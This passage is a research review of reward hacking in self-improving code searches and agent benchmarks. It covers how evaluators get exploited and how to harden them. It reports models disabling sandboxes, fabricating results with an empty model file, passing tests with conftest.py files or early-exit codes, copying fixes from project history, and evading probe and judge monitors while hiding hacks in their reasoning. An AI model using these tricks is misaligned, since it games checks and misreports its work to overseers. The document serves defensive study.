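*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence on the first two. It describes an early self-improving system that began with an "improver", a short program that asks GPT-4 for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores best. The researchers ran the improver on its own code for several rounds. The improver was supposed to respect limits on calls to the model, samples per call and uses of the scoring function.

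| Case | Limit or check | Where it was kept | Could the program change it? | Did the exploit raise the score? | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's rule H59 | Record of useful rules | Shared database | Yes | Yes | Monitored a rule with a suspiciously high value |
| GenProg's deleted files | Correct answers | Text files | Yes | Yes | Broken programs got perfect scores |
| STOP's budgets | Limits on calls and samples | Editable code and prompts | Yes | Yes | Read the generated programs |
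| AI Scientist's time limit | Maximum running time | Disputed: experiment script or runner | Only in the script | Unknown | Developers' own report |
| PostTrainBench's API key | Rule on permitted use | Prompt | No, but nothing enforced it | Unknown | Agent's log |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, node 114 | Detector of invented tool calls | Hidden code that searched for markers | Only the markers | Yes | Record of code changes |
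| AI CUDA Engineer | Comparison with a reference answer | Evaluator, in shared memory | No | Yes | Outsiders could not reproduce the speed-ups |
| o3's kernel and timer | Reference answer and clock | Memory the program could reach | Yes | Yes | METR reviewed the runs |
| AlphaEvolve's polygons | Test for equal distances | Numerical verifier | No | Yes | Research team's own account |
| Codex's false compiler | Visible tests | Test suite | No | Yes | Hidden tests |

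Four of these programs could not change the limit or check. They exploited an answer left in memory, a tolerance that was too generous, tests they could memorise or a rule that nobody enforced. Removing permission to edit the evaluator would not have stopped them.

The exploit raised the score in eight of the ten cases, but the table probably overstates how often exploits do so. Investigators often start from an implausible score, so they are less likely to notice an exploit that gains little or nothing.

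### Selection without intent

A search that keeps whatever scores best will keep an exploit as readily as a better algorithm, because both raise the score. STOP's budget limits are the clearest example. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits, most of GPT-4's initial programs obeyed them, but the ones that ignored them performed better, so the improver selected those.

Another STOP program scored an accuracy of more than 1,000%. The scoring code counted correct predictions and divided by the number of tests, but the program returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape. If 30 predictions arrive as a column and the 30 correct answers are in a row, the numerical library compares every prediction with every answer, for 900 comparisons in total. If half of them match, the "accuracy" is 450/30, or 1,500%. The unexpected shape looks like an accident that the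 search would have rewarded.

Selection can produce a false result even when the evaluator has no bug of this kind. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search over scaffolds for agents that write and repair secure code. One variant earned a perfect security score, but the gain did not carry over to other tasks. Some of the evolved code assumed, for instance, that every task contained the same type of memory error. The evaluator did run the code, but the mistake was to accept variants based on their scores on the same tasks the search was optimising.

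Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 switched off a safeguard. They had it rewrite the starting improver, which contained the setting `use_sandbox=True`, 10,000 separate times. Using a text search, they found that 0.42% of the rewrites apparently ran code outside the sandbox. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such rewrite in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0042)ⁿ, or 34% for 100 attempts and 88% for 500.

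The 10,000 rewrites were independent, but the candidates in a real search usually are not, because many descend from the same parent. If 500 candidates came in families of ten near-copies, they would behave more like 50 independent attempts, and the probability would fall to 19%. Any exploit that did appear, though, would tend to appear in a whole family.

The rate may also vary with the model (GPT-3.5's was 0.12%), the task and the stage of the search. The count is approximate because the text search matched only `use_sandbox=False` or `exec(`. It would miss other ways around the sandbox and might flag harmless code.

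A search also keeps an exploit only if it scores better than its rivals. The 10,000 rewrites did not compete in a search, so this test gives no evidence that leaving the sandbox raised a program's score. If one in five of the programs that left the sandbox outscored its rivals, the chance that 500 independent attempts would produce one worth keeping would be 34%, not 88%. If leaving the sandbox made no difference to the score, selection would not favour it.

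### Limits lost in rewriting

A system can also remove a limit when doing so doesn't improve its score. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote STOP's limits into the improver's prompt, which was part of the code that GPT-4 revised. GPT-4 often left them out of the new version for "simplification", so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver received from outside its own code.

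Small chances of deletion add up over many rewrites. Suppose each accepted rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping a particular comment. After 20 rewrites, the comment survives with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Once it is gone, the loop restores it only if its absence lowers the score.

A rule can also drop out of the text that a model reads, as the API key rule in PostTrainBench probably did. But keeping the rule in the text is not always enough. In a variant of the sandbox test, the line of code carried the comment "DO NOT CHANGE", yet GPT-4 bypassed the sandbox in 0.46% of its rewrites, compared with 0.42% without the warning. The difference is well within chance, so the warning had no measurable benefit, although a test of such a rare event could easily miss a modest one.

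Forgetfulness does not explain everything in STOP either. The researchers also enforced the limits through the object that the improver used to call the model, and at least one proposed program tried to create a new object with larger limits. GPT-4's comments on the sandbox changes mentioned efficiency or similar reasons and nothing malicious, but Zelikman and colleagues caution that a model's "intent" is ill-defined.

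### A disposition acquired in training

Training could make a model more likely to propose exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested this with 13 models from four companies. The agents had a shell, a Python interpreter and 15 minutes for each task. The tasks covered data processing, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing damaged files. Each task could be solved honestly, but the agents could also find shortcuts while exploring the files. The prompt did not mention cheating or oversight.

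In one task, an agent had to train a model and report how well it performed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker and found that the checker never loaded the trained model. The agent then invented plausible results and submitted them with an empty model file. In its reasoning, it described this as a way of "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

The main comparison is between two models that DeepSeek built from the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mostly on worked examples, exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.1–2.6% and 10.0–18.5%, do not overlap.

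Thaman rightly presents this as an association, because R1-Zero had the reinforcement learning but lacked V3's training on examples, and either difference could matter. The breakdown by type of task adds little support. It reports exploit rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3 in each of the four task families, but each family has 60 separately scored steps, so a single exploit would already give a rate of 1.7%.

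Among OpenAI's models, the exploit rate similarly rises from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which relies much more on reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning does not always lead to a high rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks and the highest success rate, 88.5%. Thaman classes it as a model trained with reinforcement learning as one part of a broader process that included safety.

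The rates also depended on how hard the honest solution was. A harder version of the tasks offered the same shortcuts, but successful honest runs needed a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The rate rose for all 13 models, including from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 increase is too small to mean much alone, but the pattern across all the models is unlikely to be chance. It suggests that a model's trained tendency to take shortcuts depends partly on how much effort they save.

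Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, protecting the evaluation code, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The models were the same, so the fall shows how much their behaviour depended on opportunity. Part of the fall comes from how the benchmark counts exploits. For example, it records an exploit whenever an agent reads a hidden folder of answers, and the hardened environment no longer contains that folder.

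These rates measure something different from the number of false gains in a search. Opus 4.5 had the highest hacking rate of the three models in Weco AI's kernel searches, where a result could count as a hack even if the model had not tried to cheat. Together, the results suggest that a search can produce many false improvements even when its model rarely takes shortcuts.

### From training to imitation

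In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a tendency to reward hack, then observed it spread. They trained four small open models on difficult programming problems, using an evaluator with known weaknesses. A program could pass by ending the test process early with a success code, by returning an object that compared as equal to anything, or by adding a `conftest.py` file that changed failures into passes. A second, stricter evaluator checked whether the program worked.

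In one experiment, the prompt described all three tricks and then took one of five positions on them. Under every prompt, reinforcement learning raised the pass rate while the share of programs that really worked stayed near zero. The two prompts that opposed hacking delayed it and reduced it modestly. They had a larger effect on some models' stated reasoning. This table gives the percentage of confirmed hacks in which the reasoning openly described the trick, as judged by another language model:

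| Position in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please hack | 98.0 | 98.7 | 91.0 | 99.3 |
| Passing is all that matters | 99.0 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| Neutral | 2.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 100.0 |
| Do not hack | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 88.6 |
| Only misaligned AIs hack | 1.0 | 1.7 | 59.3 | 89.9 |

After training under the "misaligned" prompt, the smaller Qwen model still identified the tricks as reward hacks when asked factual questions about them. But when asked about using one itself, it often described the trick as a way to prevent hacking.

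In another experiment, the training prompt did not mention the tricks, but the models had already learned about them from tens of thousands of synthetic documents that described them as misaligned behaviour. All four models still learned to hack. Hu and colleagues then gave programs written by two of these models to other models that had no such training. These programs were for different problems from the one the new model had to solve, and the prompt said that each had passed the automated grader.

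The next table gives the percentage of the new models' submissions that were confirmed hacks. To be confirmed as a hack, a submission had to contain one of the tricks, pass the weak evaluator and fail the strict one. The percentages therefore exclude submissions that copied the file but also solved the problem. The last column comes from a longer experiment in which copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro passed programs along a chain, six steps from the original source.

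| Model shown the examples | `conftest.py` file, 3 examples | `conftest.py` file, 10 examples | Early exit, 10 examples | Early exit after six steps, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 | 87.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

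Hu and colleagues think the `conftest.py` file spread more easily because it looks like ordinary test infrastructure. The prompt may have encouraged models to see it that way, since it said the test program would automatically load any extra files. The early exit looked more suspicious at first. As it passed along the chain, the programs around it became more normal and gained comments justifying it, and other models then copied it more often.

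GPT-5.5's low rates apply only to its first attempts. After seeing ten examples of the `conftest.py` trick, it produced a hack in about a quarter of the cases where it failed and received the test errors. A hack could also spread through plans written in ordinary English.

A small formula shows when hacks will spread along a chain. Let x be the small share of hacks among the programs that one agent passes on, and k the number of examples that the next agent sees. The chance that one of them is a hack is about kx. Let θ be the chance that the agent then produces a hack, and u the chance that it passes when it has seen no hacks. The share of hacks among its own passing programs is roughly

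(kθ/u)x.

Hacks spread if kθ/u is greater than 1 and die out if it is less. With five examples (k = 5) and θ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.63 for an agent that passes 80% of the time (u = 0.8). On harder problems, where the agent passes only 25% of the time, the ratio is 2. The formula assumes random, independent examples and fixed rates of copying, so it describes only the early spread of hacks.

Controls support the claim that the original models' training mattered. Models that had only read the documents, or had only gone through the reinforcement learning, led to almost no copying. The experiments are still artificial, because the researchers taught the original models about three specific tricks and then rewarded their use. The same thing could happen in a search that shows a model its best earlier candidates, as the AI CUDA Engineer did, but the study did not test that kind of search.

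### How alarming are the cases?

One view is that these are ordinary software bugs, or edits to code a program was free to change, as in the dispute over the AI Scientist's time limit. The STOP program with 1,000% accuracy and AlphaEvolve's polygons also fit this view. A programmer can fix the scoring code or tighten the verifier without any theory of models' goals. Zelikman and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 disabled the sandbox in simple ways that were easy to detect.

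In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang and colleagues argue instead that reward hacking is "not just a simple bug", because any practical score compresses a complicated aim into a few numbers. Very different behaviours can then receive the same score. For example, a checker that sees only final answers gives a valid derivation the same score as a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Strong optimisation pushes towards whichever is easier to produce, and repairing one weakness leaves others. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models become more capable.

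The evidence for that expectation is mixed. In Thaman's tests, Opus 4.5 and o3 had nearly the same success rate (88.5% and 87.9%), but the exploit rate was zero for Opus 4.5 and 11.8% for o3. Capability alone therefore does not determine a model's exploit rate.

The two views are compatible, because almost every case involved a bug or an unenforced rule, and optimisation made it matter. A human programmer might never return an array of the wrong shape, or might notice an accuracy of 1,000% and fix the error, but a search counts either result as an improvement. STOP's budgets are stronger evidence that optimisation erodes constraints than the AI Scientist's edit is, but only for limits that nothing enforced. The experiments by Hu and colleagues are the most worrying for anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning. The Llama and Gemma models trained on documents produced reasoning that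 concealed at least 99.6% of their hacks.

Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing the programs a model proposes with the programs the search keeps. If 1% of proposed programs break a limit but 20% of the kept ones do, selection accounts for most of the difference. If 20% of proposed programs break it in the first round, the model or its instructions are the cause. Repeating the search but choosing which programs to keep at random would show how much the scores contribute.

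A system may drop its compute limit by accident when it rewrites its code. To test this, an experimenter could put a comment that cannot affect the score next to the limit. If the two disappear equally often, careless rewriting is enough to explain the loss. If the limit disappears more often, something else is making its removal more likely.

A clean test of the effect of reinforcement learning would train two copies of the same base model on the same worked examples and apply reinforcement learning to only one. Both copies would then try the same tasks, one attempt at a time, with the limit clearly stated and a solution they could find without cheating. Neither DeepSeek's models nor OpenAI's allow that comparison.

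AIDE² already provides a partial test in the other direction. Srikanth and colleagues kept the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, in every research agent while the system rewrote the agents' code, so a change in the model's weights can't explain the fall in the hacking rate.

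## How can evaluators be made harder to exploit?

Designers can find many of an evaluator's flaws before a search begins. Better tests are of little use if a candidate can rewrite their results, so designers first move the scorer out of the candidate's reach, then check the data that comes back, and only then work on the tests and monitoring.

### Keep the scorer out of reach

A candidate has to run somewhere, but the scorer doesn't have to run in the same place. In the safest arrangement, a sandbox runs the candidate on the test inputs, and a separate program compares the outputs with answers that never enter the sandbox:

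```
# inside the sandbox
outputs = [candidate(x) for x in inputs]

# outside, under a different user account
score = compare(read_as_data(outputs), expected_answers)
```

Many popular benchmarks are not built this way. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten of them with BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. One was SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. It runs the candidate's patch and the tests in the same container (an isolated software environment), and the scorer accepts the results reported from there. The benchmark restores its own test files before scoring but leaves other files that the patch added, and one of those can change what the tests report.

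BenchJack's agent first finds where the benchmark's scoring starts, where the answers are, and where the scorer reads something that a candidate could have written. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers within the candidate's reach, a scorer that runs the candidate's text as code, and unnecessary permissions. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation, so altering the benchmark beforehand doesn't count.

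The audit reported 219 distinct flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. Nine of the ten exploits scored close to the maximum. The flaws vary in importance, and some can be exploited only in combination with others. Most affect either a single task or the whole benchmark.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks, and ran BenchJack again on the repaired versions. The original exploits almost all stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones:

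| Benchmark | Hackable tasks before repair | Hackable tasks after one round |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

The best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the data the scorer read came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified have similar tasks, but the repair to Pro moved the interpretation of test results outside the container, made the working folder read-only and cut off network access. The repair to FrontierSWE added a script to clean up the scoring environment, but the agent still had full control of that environment, and BenchJack got around the script.

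Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four benchmarks at the top of the table. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each benchmark were hackable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld. The same coding agent, Claude Code, made both the attacks and the repairs, so a different attacker might still succeed. The audit measures how much cheating is possible on a benchmark. The researchers did not test whether models use these exploits in ordinary runs, and they concede that some may be hard for a model to devise.

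Separation also has to cover everything the scorer reads, including logs like the one that node 114 changed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A useful check, from the checklist published with BenchJack, is to consider what would happen if the agent controlled each input to the scorer.

### Check what comes back

Even a well-isolated scorer has to read the candidate's output, which may have the wrong type or shape. That was how a program in the Self-Taught Optimizer scored an accuracy above 1,000%. A few checks would have rejected its answer:

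```
def checked_accuracy(text, truth):
    answers = parse_json(text)    # read as data, never run as code
    if type(answers) is not list or len(answers) != len(truth):
        return REJECTED
    for a in answers:
        if type(a) is not int or a not in LABELS:
            return REJECTED
    correct = sum(a == t for a, t in zip(answers, truth))
    return correct / len(truth)
```

Suppose there are 30 correct answers and the candidate returns its predictions as a column. In JSON, a plain-text data format, the column becomes a list of 30 one-item lists. The function rejects this list because each item is a list instead of a whole number, even though the length is right. An answer that passes these checks can only score from 0 to 1. Using JSON also prevents the trick from ImpossibleBench in which a program returned an object that compared as equal to anything, because JSON can hold numbers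 and text but not an object's own rules for comparison.

Evaluators must count a rejected answer as a failure. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, turned every scoring error into a missing score, and later code did not treat a missing score as a failure. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, checked whether all of a run's test results were passes. A run with no results passed this check, for the same reason that GenProg's empty list counted as sorted. The BenchJack checklist recommends running an agent that gives only empty answers. If that agent scores above zero on a task, the task's scorer is faulty.

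Reported speeds need a range check too. The memory limit described earlier for GPU kernels fits into two lines:

```
if seconds < bytes_moved / peak_bandwidth:
    return REJECTED
```

The rule works only for data too large for the processor's small, fast caches, and it misses false times that are still physically possible. If the true time is 20 milliseconds, a broken timer could report 10 without breaking the rule. The other checks on kernels, such as varying the input shapes and timing by several methods, are therefore still needed. An impossible time also suggests that the timer itself is wrong, which is a good reason to stop the search and inspect the evaluator before trusting any other scores.

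Among BenchJack's repairs, the most reliable change of this kind was to stop running the candidate's text as code and accept only plain data or a short list of permitted operations. This worked in four benchmarks. After its repair, NetArena still ran the candidate's code inside the scorer's process, with fewer commands available, and 69% of its tasks remained hackable.

A format check cannot show that a result is genuine. The repaired SWE-bench Verified accepted a reported pass only if it had the form of a real test name, so BenchJack forged results with properly formed names. Some WebArena tasks have a related weakness because they accept any answer that contains the right word or number. After the first repair, one fixed answer containing the numbers from 0 to 999, "yes", "no" and a few similar words still passed 52 of the 812 tasks.

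### Select on hidden results, and replace them

A correct scorer can still reward a program that has memorised the visible tests. Choosing between candidates by their scores on hidden tests, as AIDE² did with its agents, removes any advantage from memorising the visible ones.

Evaluators have to make the hidden answers unavailable, and leaving them out of the task folder is not enough. MLE-bench took its private test data from public competition data, using a random split with a fixed seed. Anyone with the public data could repeat the split and recover the answers. A fix made the split unpredictable, but many rows kept identifiers that matched the public files, so 74 of the 75 competitions remained hackable.

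Hidden tests also lose their value with use, even if nobody ever sees them. For example, a program can get a perfect score on 100 hidden yes-or-no questions without reading them. It starts by answering yes to everything. The search then changes one answer at a time and keeps the change only if the score rises. Each change reveals the correct answer to one question, so 100 changes are enough.

Ordinary searches leak more slowly, mostly through luck. Suppose that 100 candidates would each pass 70% of all possible tests, and the hidden set contains 100 tests. The standard deviation of each score is

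√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best of ten will score about 77% on average and the best of 100 about 81%, although no candidate is better than any other. Candidates that share a parent tend to fail the same tests, so the effect is usually smaller than this. But the next generation descends from the lucky winner, and it may inherit whatever helped on those particular tests. Over many rounds, the search can fit itself to the hidden set.

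Designers can slow the leak in several ways:

- **More tests.** With 10,000 hidden tests instead of 100, the best of the 100 equal candidates would score only about 71%.
- **Less feedback.** An exact score out of 100 can reveal more than six bits of information, while a decision to accept or reject reveals at most one. The SEAL audit told its agents only the decision.
- **Fresh tests.** If a program can generate new inputs for each round, there is no fixed set to memorise, although candidates may still adapt to the habits of the generator.
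- **A final set used once.** A score used to choose the winner is no longer an unbiased estimate of its quality. A third set of tests, which plays no part in the search, gives a fairer estimate.

Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE²'s final agent on benchmarks that had played no part in selection. If developers change a system because of a disappointing final score and then rerun the same tests, those tests become part of selection too.

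### Widen the visible tests

Evaluators can use hidden scores to reject a bad candidate, but the agent relies on visible tests to learn what to fix. Zhao and colleagues tried to make the visible tests a better guide in SpecBench, whose hidden tests combine several features. They compared three sets of visible tests while keeping the hidden tests the same. The first set checked single features, the second also included combinations, and the third added combinations about as difficult as those in the hidden tests.

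Adding combinations reduced the gap between the visible and hidden scores from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database program. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed.

Zhao and colleagues think wider tests help an agent that can write the program but doesn't know what is wrong with it. The extra database tests showed the agent which features failed together. The compiler's parts depend closely on one another, so a fix for one test could break another. They think the agent struggled to satisfy all the tests at once.

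These are single tasks, and the database has only 11 hidden tests. If each counts equally, one test is worth about 9 points, so the improvement amounts to roughly three tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores can also shrink when the program hasn't improved. Suppose a program passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, a gap of 35 points. If the designer adds visible tests that the program fails, its visible score might fall to 75%, which cuts the gap to 15 points. A fair trial therefore has to compare the hidden scores, not just the gaps.

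Extra tests can do harm if some of them are wrong. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems in folders where they could read and edit the tests. Nine problems were ambiguous, usually because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. One asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the test accepted only 20250126 and 1.

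A legitimate solution has almost no chance of passing such a test. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded the expected answers for four of the nine ambiguous problems, but for only one of the other 145. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so for three problems in each group. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference suggests that some apparent cheating results from faulty tests. In ordinary software work, a user might prefer an agent that corrected the test, as long as it reported the change.

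### Watch for unexpected scores

Some exploits will survive all these measures, so someone has to check how the programs get their scores. The first sign of an exploit is often a score that doesn't fit with the others. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend in training, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20%, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks didn't make a similar jump.

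The team soon found the cause. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent has to fix an old version of a real project, and the project folder still contained the record of later changes, including the correct fix. The model had learned to search that record. Someone had reported this flaw the year before, and Adams and colleagues found it in other benchmarks as well. According to Wang and colleagues, the model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a published score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from project histories.

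Poolside removed the later history, then read more of the model's runs and found further shortcuts. The agent looked for the original project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Blocking GitHub worked for this family of benchmarks, but it also interfered with installing software that the evaluation needed. Agents then tried web archives, other code-hosting sites and package collections. Cutting off the internet would stop this, but some tasks need internet access, and looking things up is part of a programmer's work. One agent found a program, posted on its author's website, that resembled part of the agent's task but did not solve it, and the team could not easily say whether using the program was cheating.

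Poolside also added an instruction not to copy solutions from the web or the project's history. Early tests showed less cheating, but some remained. The instruction also means that an agent that still copies can't be excused for not having been told the rule. The team is now building language-model judges to detect the known shortcuts, while people and review agents continue to read samples for new ones.

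The sudden jump in scores helped expose the exploit because the model found a large shortcut quickly. An exploit that spread gradually, or raised scores on every benchmark at once, would have been harder to notice.

### Model judges and hidden tests

Gabor and colleagues compared language-model judges with hidden tests as ways to detect cheating. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. They suspected a program of cheating if it passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Each judge read the problem and the finished program, then classified the program as a legitimate attempt, a hack or a heuristic. A heuristic here means a partial method that happens to work on many tests. For example, one program solved small inputs properly and printed 0 for all large ones.

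Fourteen programs from the three agents in the study passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Some bad programs also passed the hidden tests, including three of Claude Code's heuristics, and some hacks went undetected because they failed the visible tests as well.

On the unambiguous problems, the judge based on GPT-5 caught every known hack and wrongly flagged one program. Judges based on GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors. The researchers conclude that judges work better than hidden tests, but the sample is very small. They count 12 hacks among 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, and judging from their percentages, only about four of these were on unambiguous problems. People also fully reviewed only the programs that at least one method had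 flagged, plus a few others, so they could have missed hacks that no method detected.

Contest programs are short, which probably makes cheating easier to recognise. Gabor and colleagues note that the judges in ImpossibleBench did much worse on SWE-bench's larger projects. They suggest using hidden tests, which take little compute, as a first filter for clear hacks, since no program with hard-coded answers passed all the hidden tests on an unambiguous problem.

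A third method, an alarm for changes to the test files, produced six alerts, all triggered by Google's Gemini CLI. These were real violations, but none had produced a false score. In five, the agent had deleted the files after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had edited the test script and removed the time limit, but its solution was also correct under the original script.

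### Asking the model to check itself

An option that requires fewer resources is to have the searching model review its own work. Zhao and colleagues tried this on GPU kernels and contest problems. At certain points, the model saw the search's history of code changes and scores and had to judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it judged that it was, later prompts included a warning. The scoring and the rule for selecting candidates did not change.

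The table gives the share of optimisations that raised the visible score but not the hidden one, averaged over three models:

| When the model reviewed its work | Kernels | ALE-Bench contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step, with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step, with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step, with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
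| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The best setting for kernels was the worst for contest problems. It is also hard to see why about 15 reviews in a 100-step search should help when 10 or 20 do not, so the 61.5% figure needs confirmation before anyone relies on it. At most, a review can lead the model to propose different code, and the search still keeps whichever code has the highest visible score.

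### Penalties and screening during training

Developers can also use a monitor while they train a model, before it takes part in a search. *Steering RL Training* reports a trial with Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained by reinforcement learning to solve programming problems. The evaluator had a deliberate flaw that let a solution replace the function that tested it. The model almost never exploited the flaw before training, but in every run it had discovered it after 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, it cheated on 79% of the problems.

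When a solution was flagged, the researchers either reduced its reward (a penalty) or left it out of the calculation that updates the model (screening). With a perfect monitor, the final hacking rate was close to zero with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Screening did slightly worse because the model could still learn habits that tend to accompany cheating, such as replacing the test function even when its solution was correct.

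Real monitors make mistakes. One monitor in the trial was a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the network as it produces an answer. When used to apply penalties, the probe prevented hacking in all three runs. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training but caught most of the hacks. Penalties based on the judge still gave some protection, but they considerably reduced the model's programming ability because they also fell on honest solutions. When the judge was used for screening, two of three runs ended in hacking.

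In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. One model had started writing unusually long answers, which the judge assessed less accurately. With three runs per setting, this is only weak evidence that models were learning to exploit the monitor.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the test with ten runs per setting, which gives much stronger evidence. Most runs with a penalty from a probe or a judge still ended in hacking. The probe may have done worse because the researchers trained it on data from other tasks, whereas the earlier probe had seen examples from the same problem set. Training also lasted 400 steps instead of 200.

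The models learned to make their hacks look legitimate. Under a judge, 29% of hacks included an explanation after the code and 21% printed labeled test cases, compared with 5% for each without a monitor. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's errors, so neither explains much of the evasion alone. Against the probe, models first used kinds of hacks that it already misclassified. Once hacking had become common, the network's activations also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score.

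For comparison, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that had access to the right answer but gave the wrong verdict at random 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Those that were wrong 10% or 30% of the time did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, whereas a judge swayed by explanations makes the same mistake every time.

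The rewards show how accurate a random monitor must be. A correct solution earned 3 points and code that ran earned another 0.5. The paper's figures fit a penalty of 3 points. Let a be the monitor's accuracy and s the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. The average rewards are then

hack: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a).

With a = 0.9 and s = 0.35, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25. Honest attempts earn more whenever a > 1 − s/2, so at s = 0.35 the accuracy must be above 82.5%. If the model can solve 60% of the problems, the accuracy only has to be above 70%. This fits another finding in the paper, that adding easier problems to the training reduced hacking.

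Monitors suppressed more hacking when they intervened more often or imposed stronger penalties, but they also gave the model more information about what they detected, and models evaded them more often. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before its verdict helped one judge and hurt another. Wong and colleagues used these findings to redesign the monitors for two other tasks, medical advice and short biographies. Some of the redesigned monitors reduced hacking to its level before training.

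These experiments changed a model's weights, but a code search could evade a judge in much the same way. If the judge's verdicts affect which candidates survive, the search will favour hacks that the judge misses, along with any comments or explanations that helped them pass. A designer can test for this with a second judge whose verdicts never affect selection. If the first judge flags fewer and fewer candidates while the second flags as many as before, the search is probably selecting hacks that the first judge misses.

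## What can hard resource limits do, and where do they fail?

Even with a flawless evaluator, controlling the resources a candidate program uses before it is scored requires hard limits that the program cannot edit. A supervisor can end the run at a deadline. The operating system can cap processor time, memory, disk space and the number of processes, and can block network access. A metering service can count calls to the language model. These are ordinary engineering tools, and the difficulty is covering every resource the program can use.

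### Limits on the whole run

On Linux, an engineer can put a program in a control group, or cgroup, and set resource limits for the whole group. Docker and other container software set limits this way. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the Linux documentation for the feature, explains that each process (a running program) belongs to exactly one group, and that any process it starts begins in the same group. Groups can contain smaller groups, which cannot override the larger group's limits.

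An engineer can let a system that runs its own candidates create a subgroup for each one, but withhold permission to change the limits on the system's own group. If that group is limited to 64 gigabytes of memory, Linux still lets the system create eight subgroups with limits of 16 gigabytes each, which add up to 128 gigabytes. However, the eight candidates together cannot use more than 64.

A search could run under such limits as follows, in simplified form:

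```
write("run42/cpu.max", "400000 100000")
write("run42/memory.max", "16G")
write("run42/pids.max", "200")
start("python search.py", group="run42", user="candidate")
wait_until_empty("run42", at_most=3600)
write("run42/cgroup.kill", "1")
```

A supervisor runs these lines outside the group, under a different user account from the search. The first line allows the group 400,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 microseconds, the equivalent of four processors, so the run can use at most four processor-hours in an hour. The next two lines cap the group's memory at 16 gigabytes and its number of processes at 200. The supervisor then waits until the group is empty or an hour has passed, and kills any remaining processes.

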